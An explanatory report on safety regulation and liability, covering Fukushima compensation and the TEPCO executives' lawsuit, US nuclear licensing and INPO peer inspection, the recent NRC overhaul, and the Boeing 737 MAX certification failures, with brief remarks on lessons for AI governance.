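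On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water knocked out the power supply, and three reactors melted down. The government did not apply the exception that would have freed TEPCO from liability.

By March 2026, TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation (about $81 billion at the June 2025 exchange rate), according to figures that Japan's Board of Audit published in November 2026 (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026). About two thirds went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and the rest paid for decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil. TEPCO expects the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion, an estimate that has risen with every revision of its business plan. Decommissioning will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion.

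A year before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion. It was required to have ¥120 billion of cover, about 1 percent of what it has since paid.

### How the state kept TEPCO alive

If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would have collected before the victims, because Japanese law gave electricity companies' bonds priority. The government chose to keep the company going and lend it money to compensate the victims. It set up a fund in 2011 and has given the fund special bonds, now worth up to ¥15.4 trillion, which can be exchanged for cash when TEPCO needs to pay claims. In 2012 the fund bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO's shares, which gave it a majority of the votes.

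The fund repays the state from several sources. One is a general contribution that all of Japan's nuclear operators together pay, totalling ¥194.6 billion a year, with nearly two thirds coming from companies other than TEPCO. This resembles the American retrospective premium, except that Japan imposed it only after the accident. The other companies had no reason to expect the charge, so it could not have encouraged them to monitor TEPCO beforehand.

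TEPCO also pays a special contribution, which depends on what it can afford. It paid nothing for the 2022 financial year, when high fuel prices caused a loss. It paid ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025. The fund also plans to sell its TEPCO shares.

If everything goes to plan, the state will recover its money in the 2050 financial year. The plan assumes that TEPCO's shares will sell for ¥1,500 each, but their average price in the 2025 financial year was ¥615. If the price and the special contribution do not change, repayment will take until 2065. In either case, TEPCO's own contributions would cover at most a little over a third of the ¥15.4 trillion. Taxpayers also pay the interest on the state's borrowing, which the auditors put at ¥102 billion a year at March 2026 interest rates.

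TEPCO still depends on this help. It announced new financial assistance from the fund every month from August to November 2026, and FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026) describes the company as effectively bankrupt since 2011.

Armour and Gordon expected that after a physical disaster a government would be more likely to threaten the company than to save it. TEPCO is a large exception. Its shares had traded above ¥2,000 before the accident, and its shareholders lost most of their money but not all of it. Its bondholders were paid in full. Other companies that supply something a country can't do without may expect similar treatment, which makes unlimited liability less frightening to the people who finance them.

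The rescue did get money to victims, though many waited a long time for the full amount. After court rulings, a government panel widened its guidelines on compensation for mental distress in December 2022. According to 日本時事新聞, TEPCO then paid another ¥348 billion to about 1.37 million people. About 60,000 others had still not received a claim form, mostly because TEPCO did not know where they lived. More than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

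Others sued for more. MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a paper from Japan's science ministry, lists eight suits with about 1,900 plaintiffs that ended only in January 2026. Many evacuees also sought damages from the state for regulating TEPCO poorly, but the Supreme Court rejected that claim by three votes to one in 2022, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. Lower courts have followed that ruling. In September 2026 an Osaka court ruled on a suit by 221 evacuees seeking ¥2.9 billion. It awarded some of them a total of about ¥90 million from TEPCO and nothing from the state, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*.

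### The case against TEPCO's executives

TEPCO was liable whether or not anyone there had been careless. In 2012 a group of shareholders brought a separate suit on the company's behalf, accusing its leaders of carelessness. Any damages would go to TEPCO, not to the evacuees.

The dispute goes back to 2002, when a government earthquake body estimated that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It gave the area off Fukushima about a 6 percent chance of one within 30 years. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings of four reactors stood at 10 metres.

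According to the full judgment on the Courts of Japan website, engineers presented the figure to the deputy head of the nuclear division in June 2008, along with rough plans for a wall about 10 metres high. He asked for further studies. The following month he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers examine the assessment, which would take about three years, before TEPCO built anything. In February 2009 a manager told a meeting attended by the company's top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked what the estimate was based on.

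In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion ($97 billion at the time), as Fortune (2022) reported. The court found that they could have recognised the danger and should have promptly ordered protective work, which would very probably have prevented the accident. It cleared a fifth executive because he failed in his duty only in mid-2010, when it may have been too late to prevent the accident. The award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

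The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on 6 June 2025. The court did agree with the shareholders that they did not have to show the executives could have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one, because any wave above 10 metres could have cut off the power.

The shareholders lost because the court required a stronger warning than the executives had received. The court reasoned that if such a wave could arrive at any time, the executives would have had to shut the plant down while TEPCO built defences. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown, even to people who cared mainly about the electricity supply. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23 percent of the demand in its area, and replacing their output meant burning fuel that cost more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour.

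The court thought the 2002 assessment was not good enough for that. The body that produced it had rated its confidence in the location and probability as C on a scale from A to D. When the civil engineers' society surveyed six earthquake specialists in 2004, they gave an average weight of 0.6 out of 1 to the idea that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. The regulator had not objected when TEPCO treated the assessment as a matter for research, and the other companies and academics TEPCO later consulted accepted its plan to wait.

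Courts usually expect more care when the possible harm is greater, so a severe danger justifies precautions even if it is unlikely. Here, oddly, the severity of a meltdown led the court to require stronger evidence, because it treated a shutdown as the only adequate response and a shutdown was costly. The shareholders had proposed the cheaper step of making the buildings watertight within about two years. The court replied that nobody at the time would have relied on that alone against a wave several metres above the ground, and that the plant would have had to stop during the work anyway.

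The shareholders also argued that the executives had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk, much like an American claim for breach of the duty of oversight. The court said they had not specified what system was missing. It added that without a foreseeable tsunami, a better system would have made no difference to the accident. That is debatable, since one purpose of such a system is to make people ask about warnings like the estimate of a 14-metre tsunami.

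Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, said the ruling meant that nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The judgment doesn't go quite that far, because the court said that after Fukushima, courts should hold directors of nuclear companies to a stricter duty and accept less specific warnings. The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026. In a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court acquitted two of the former executives in March 2025 (CNIC, *News Watch*).

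Even a final victory would have brought in very little of the money, because far less can be collected from a person than from a company. One of the four died in October 2024. All but one of his heirs renounced the inheritance, and the remaining one accepted it on the condition that he would owe no more than the estate was worth.

### Compensation and deterrence

In 2011 the American scheme could have raised $11.975 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief Funds*. That is about a seventh of what TEPCO has paid so far, and today's $16 billion would cover about a fifth. After an American accident on the scale of Fukushima, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. Japanese victims had a legal claim to full compensation from the start, with no fixed limit, although the Japanese government had to find most of the money. The American scheme has the advantage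 that its first $16 billion is agreed in advance.

Unlimited liability had two weaknesses as a deterrent at TEPCO. First, the company could lose no more than its ¥2.5 trillion in net assets, about an eighth of what the accident will cost. Second, the size of the threat depended on which estimate TEPCO believed. A study it commissioned in 2003 and received in December 2004 put the yearly chance of a wave reaching 10 metres at just under 1 in 100,000. With total costs of about ¥20 trillion, the expected loss was roughly ¥200 million a year. The 6 percent figure from 2002 implies nearly ¥40 billion a year if every such earthquake flooded the plant, which the High Court noted was not certain. Liability gives a company little reason to spend money on a danger it considers remote, and it encourages the company to prefer the lower estimate.

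Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai Daini plant further down the coast, faced the same unlimited liability and knew of the same assessment. Between December 2008 and September 2009 it built tsunami defences there, including an embankment and flood doors. The High Court considered the doors inadequate and did not accept that the company had believed a larger wave was coming. But when Japan Atomic Power held an internal meeting about TEPCO's plan to wait for more research, someone at the company asked whether it was all right to put things off like this.

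## Nuclear licensing and peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a nearly new reactor whose operators had all passed the regulator's exams. It began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge reading led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, so they made things worse by cutting back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

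Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut off the emergency water too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. In early 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could wreck a core, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had still not sent them by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

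President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. It found that the operators' training had met the NRC's standards but that the standards were "shallow", as Time's *Energy* reported. The regulator and the companies had come to equate following the rules with being safe. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards, but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". The industry would also have to set and police its own standards.

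The judgment-proof problem explains little of this. A larger threat of damages would not have told the operators what the light meant.

### What a licence requires

A company that wants to run a reactor must first persuade the NRC that it will be safe, whereas a heater maker can sell its product and answer for it later. The company submits a safety analysis, usually thousands of pages long, which covers a set of accidents such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. For each accident, it must show that the safety systems would cope even if one component failed at the worst moment. It must also show that the site is suitable, its staff are competent, it can pay for the project and there is a workable emergency plan. The legal test is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public.

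NRC staff check the analysis, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, gives a separate opinion. Neighbours can contest parts of the application at a hearing. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time.

The NRC continues to supervise a plant once it is running. After Three Mile Island, it expanded a young programme of resident inspectors until at least two worked full-time at every site. They watch the control room, read maintenance records and follow up faults. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which is a much bigger threat than a fine. A large idle reactor loses roughly $1 million worth of electricity a day, while the fine the NRC proposed for the owner of Three Mile Island was $155,000, the legal maximum.

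A safety analysis covers the accidents that engineers once thought worth designing against, which are not necessarily the likely ones. Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to try to find the likely ones. They start with an event that could begin an accident, work out what else would have to fail before the core melted, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Adding the results for all the paths gives an estimate of how often the core would be damaged.

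Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one outage in 2,500, so the plant is left without power once in 50,000 years. If a single cause, such as a flood or a botched repair, also disables both generators in one outage in 500, the plant is left without power once in about 8,300 years, and the shared cause accounts for about five-sixths of the risk. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators.

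The first full assessment of this kind, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the American government, came out in 1975. It attributed more of the danger to small leaks and human error than to the huge pipe breaks that had dominated licensing. Other scientists complained that it understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. Two months later a small leak and human error wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island. The method has been central to American nuclear safety ever since, and the NRC's benchmark is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. But analysts who use it, like the committees that write heater standards, can miss a hazard that nobody has thought of.

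### Inspection by other power companies

The industry took up Kemeny's other recommendation within two months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees traces its founding to the owners' fear of a backlash against them all. The NRC tended to respond to one company's failure with new rules for every company, so a well-run company could lose its investment through another company's carelessness. Local monopolies, which most power companies then had, made cooperation easier. The companies were not competing for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew about safety.

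The commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, describes how INPO worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site watching people work, and a week or two writing the report. INPO discouraged box-ticking, so the reports were not checklists. It also matched industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't do.

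INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and only 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner with the other conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

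The meeting gave chief executives a personal reason to know what was going on in their reactors. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he was always clear about the company's two reactors in Michigan but less so about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. Directors' duty of oversight is meant to achieve the same result, but directors rarely have to account for a bad safety report in front of their peers.

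The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to the owners' plants, charges less for plants with the best INPO grades. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO, and a company that left INPO would probably lose its cover.

INPO cannot revoke a licence, and Rees describes it as relying on the threat of action by the NRC. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems from December 1984, and it later emerged that control room staff had been sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in March 1987. An INPO panel then criticised the owner's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. People in the industry saw this as proof of INPO's power, although it happened more than two years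 after INPO began reporting the problems, and only after the NRC had intervened.

Only the companies see the grades. INPO shares lessons from one plant with the rest without naming the plant, and it tells the NRC about serious problems. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant graded 4 from finding out.

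### What improved, and why

American reactors have become far more reliable. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90 percent or more in most years since 2000. In 1980 a typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and now it averages less than one. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and the oil-spill commission reported a sixfold fall in the industry's radiation accident rate since the 1980s.

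The absence of meltdowns since the accident is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If the true rate were one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, which is the NRC's benchmark, there would still be a 64 percent chance of seeing none. At one per 100,000, the chance would be 96 percent. A rate as high as one per 1,000 is therefore very unlikely, but the record is too short to establish whether the industry only meets the benchmark or beats it tenfold. Regulators have to rely on smaller faults and risk assessments to judge that.

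It is also hard to say what caused the improvement. Every nuclear company joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was rewriting its own rules at the same time. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some of their worst plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised operating performance by about 10 percent, mostly because plants spent less time shut down. Catherine Hausman, another economist, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales.

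Hausman's result suggests that profit and safety don't always conflict. An unplanned shutdown is a warning sign and also costs the owner a day's revenue, so an owner trying to avoid that loss will fix many of the faults that also threaten safety. The profit motive gives owners less reason to fix dangerous faults that don't interrupt production.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole the size of a football in its steel lid. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick had held in the water there, at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

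There had been plenty of signs. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits streaming from the lid. Air-monitor filters that normally lasted weeks were clogging with rust every day or two. The owner, FirstEnergy, kept replacing the filters and postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

By the autumn of 2001, the NRC knew that similar nozzles had cracked at other plants. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. Staff had also, in effect, demanded proof of danger before they would act, much as the Tokyo High Court did in TEPCO's case. But the licence required FirstEnergy to provide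 reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

INPO's peer inspectors also missed the hole, although they visited the plant repeatedly as the hole grew. The NRC's performance indicators for the plant were all green, the best rating. The chief executives who met in private could not put pressure on FirstEnergy over a hole that no inspector had found. The NRC and INPO had different staff and methods, but both relied heavily on what FirstEnergy told them, and FirstEnergy had overstated to the NRC how thorough its past inspections of the lid were.

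The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, sixty times its benchmark. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to resolve a criminal case over its statements to the NRC.

### Did licensing make nuclear power too expensive?

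Critics of the NRC think the larger failure is the reactors that nobody built. Coal smoke kills people every year, while nuclear power stations very rarely do. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If excessive caution keeps a reactor from replacing a coal plant, more people die. But people don't blame the regulator for those deaths as they would for a meltdown. Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that the reforms proposed after 1979 left these incentives unchanged, because they reorganised the agency without giving it any stake in cheap, clean electricity.

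The cost of the rules is hard to measure, partly because much of it comes from delay and redesign. In 2017 the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, put the regulatory burden at roughly $60 million a year for an average plant. For a plant with one large reactor, that would be about three quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or around a quarter of the cost of running an existing plant. Developers of new designs bear the expense before they earn any revenue from them. NuScale, which develops small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its first design.

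Construction costs rose much more than that, and regulation explains only some of the increase. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that the cost per unit of capacity roughly tripled for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. An MIT team under Jessika Trancik reported in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. It also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. Contractors started with an unfinished design and received faulty components, but the need for NRC approval of changes also slowed the work.

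Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, blames cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance for the lack of new reactors. Lyman calls the current overhaul of the NRC "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation was responsible (Camacho 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Overregulation probably accounts for some of the cost of reactors, but it would have to account for a very large share for lighter rules alone to bring about a building boom.

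### The NRC since 2025

President Trump ordered the overhaul in May 2025. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise all its regulations, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, which used to take several years. In the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to work faster.

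The NRC lost much of its independence from the White House in the same period. A February 2025 order requires independent agencies to submit significant rules to a White House office before publishing them, and the NRC told Camacho that the president settles any disagreement between the two. Commissioners used to vote on draft rules in public and give their reasons. WBHM's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* reports that they now vote in closed session before the White House review.

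In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who called the dismissal illegal. The Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter concerns the same presidential power. By February 2026 the commission had lost more than 10 percent of its staff. Three serving officials told Camacho that it now made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, whose duties include promoting nuclear power. Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in the 1970s to avoid this conflict.

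The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, wrote in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, replied that the agency follows general policy like any executive agency but still makes its own regulatory decisions, and that it will take more than 18 months to review an application if safety requires it. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports both positions. Outsiders can't easily check Nieh's account because the discussions that would settle the matter now happen in private.

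The White House review has also slowed some rules. In March 2026, NRC officials still expected to meet the order's 23 November deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. By September, the main rules on reactor licensing and radiation were not due until February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

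Some of the changes are mainly procedural. Under a rule the NRC completed in October, most contested hearings should finish in about a year and can begin while staff are still reviewing the application. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the rule does not change the standards for a licence.

Other changes reduce the number of independent checks. The NRC is limiting its outside expert committee's reviews to novel designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Another NRC rule lets an applicant rely on the Energy Department's or the Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor. An NRC chairman told senators in 2025 that an Energy Department official had expected the agency to "sort of rubber-stamp"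 such designs. Someone familiar with that meeting disputed the account and told Camacho that the official had only proposed simultaneous reviews.

The proposed radiation rule would replace the principle that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds. Companies have long complained that the principle has no stopping point, since someone can always argue that a slightly lower dose is achievable. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh that counts 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asks whether anyone has assessed the revisions' combined effect on safety. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) also wants faster licensing but would prefer narrow adjustments and lower application fees.

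In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners also approved changes that, with related measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation and clear evidence that plants now perform better. Some of the inspections the NRC dropped had found few problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that annual security inspections will fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170.

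Those 25 years include Davis-Besse, which looked fine on the NRC's indicators until workers found the hole. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety. The NRC also told its staff to cut two members from the teams that check how plants find and fix their own faults, and to send those teams only once every three years. At Davis-Besse, the plant's own records showed the clogged filters and the rust on the lid long before anyone acted on them.

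## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification and a board that did not ask

The inspectors at Davis-Besse relied too heavily on what the plant's owner told them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on the manufacturer even more, because it lets Boeing's own employees approve much of a design on its behalf. For decades this seemed to work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded an airliner in 1968–1977. In 2018–2022, a period that includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the figure was one for every 13.7 million.

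### How flying became safe

An airliner needs the FAA's approval at three stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators chose that limit when airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours, about a tenth of them due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that a design had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so each could happen only once in a billion hours if the total was to stay below one accident per ten million hours.

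Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers rely on backups and multiply failure rates, as nuclear risk analysts do. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet the target comfortably. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault can be catastrophic. They allow a "major" failure, which gives the crew more work but shouldn't kill anyone, up to once in 100,000 hours.

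Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its pilots misread an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. A United crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but United warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such incidents for the whole industry. NASA shares the reports without names, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty.

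The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, investigates the causes of accidents. Its reports cannot serve as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate with investigators.

These methods benefit from a great deal of practice. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. 2025 was deadlier, as a collision over Washington and a crash in Ahmedabad together killed 327 people, but flying is still far safer than it was in the 1970s.

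### A system that relied on one sensor

In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing's customers began to consider switching. Developing an entirely new aircraft could have taken Boeing a decade. In August 2011 its board instead approved larger engines for the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA would review mainly the changes, and pilots would need little retraining.

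Boeing had a large financial stake in the second point. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The new engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. At first MCAS acted only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail much further and dropped the G-force condition. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a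 false reading from one could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Relying on one sensor was acceptable only because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. That classification assumed pilots would react within four seconds, which the FAA's guidance allowed. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

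Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation software as a model for AI. Its main standard, DO-178C, requires developers to document their work so that regulators can trace and audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The MAX shows a limit of such standards, because the MCAS code worked as Boeing had designed it, but Boeing's assumptions about sensors and pilots were wrong.

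### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of a product on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has delegated some of its work for most of its history because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part, and because the people who know a design best usually work for the company. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

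In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. At least four such representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the new version.

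Some representatives saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and another worried in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly. Their colleagues dismissed the second concern, and it never reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Boeing had the expertise that justifies delegation, but its experts reported to managers who had to meet a schedule.

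The official reviews disagree about how much to blame delegation. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes it as excessive. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had never examined MCAS as a whole. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

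The House investigators accept that some of the silence broke no rule, but they argue that if two aircraft of a compliant design can crash within five months, the rules are at fault. More FAA staff would not have been enough on their own, because FAA managers could overrule their engineers, as they did over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out that the crew should cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the cut-off switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

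Boeing sent airlines instructions that did not name MCAS, and the FAA ordered the company to add a procedure to the flight manual. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware ruling on the conduct of Boeing's directors, says FAA analysts estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it. Even if the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, that would be nearly thirty times the permitted rate. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

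On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had cut the power to the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. American investigators later said that the crew's failure to slow down had contributed to the crash. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had assumed in its safety case that ordinary crews would cope with a system most of them had barely heard of.

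Regulators who did not depend on Boeing stopped the MAX. China grounded it the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and European and Canadian authorities followed. The FAA was still defending the aircraft on 12 March and grounded it on the 13th, after flight data showed the same pattern of dives and climbs as in the Lion Air crash. The foreign authorities' independence helped after the crash, but they had done little to catch the fault beforehand because most had originally relied on the FAA's approval.

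The American grounding lasted 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots must train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. It also gave the FAA a say in choosing the manufacturers' employees who represent it, and made it illegal to interfere with those employees' work.

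### The duty of oversight

The crashes also cost Boeing's shareholders billions of dollars, and some of them sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The duty of oversight dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware judge, William Allen, described breach of this duty as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

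In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, meaning that they know they are neglecting it. Shareholders can show this by proving either that the board made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that it had one and consciously ignored the warnings.

For years judges dismissed most of these claims early. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had given customers listeria, killing three. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular reports on it and no schedule for discussing it. The court said that directors had to make some effort to oversee the risk most central to the company's business, and that Blue Bell's routine compliance with food regulations did not show that its board was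 monitoring safety.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that even after the ruling, Delaware courts dismissed a suit over the 2020 hacking of the software company SolarWinds, because shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. No court has yet decided whether the safety of self-improving AI is as central to a company as food safety was to Blue Bell.

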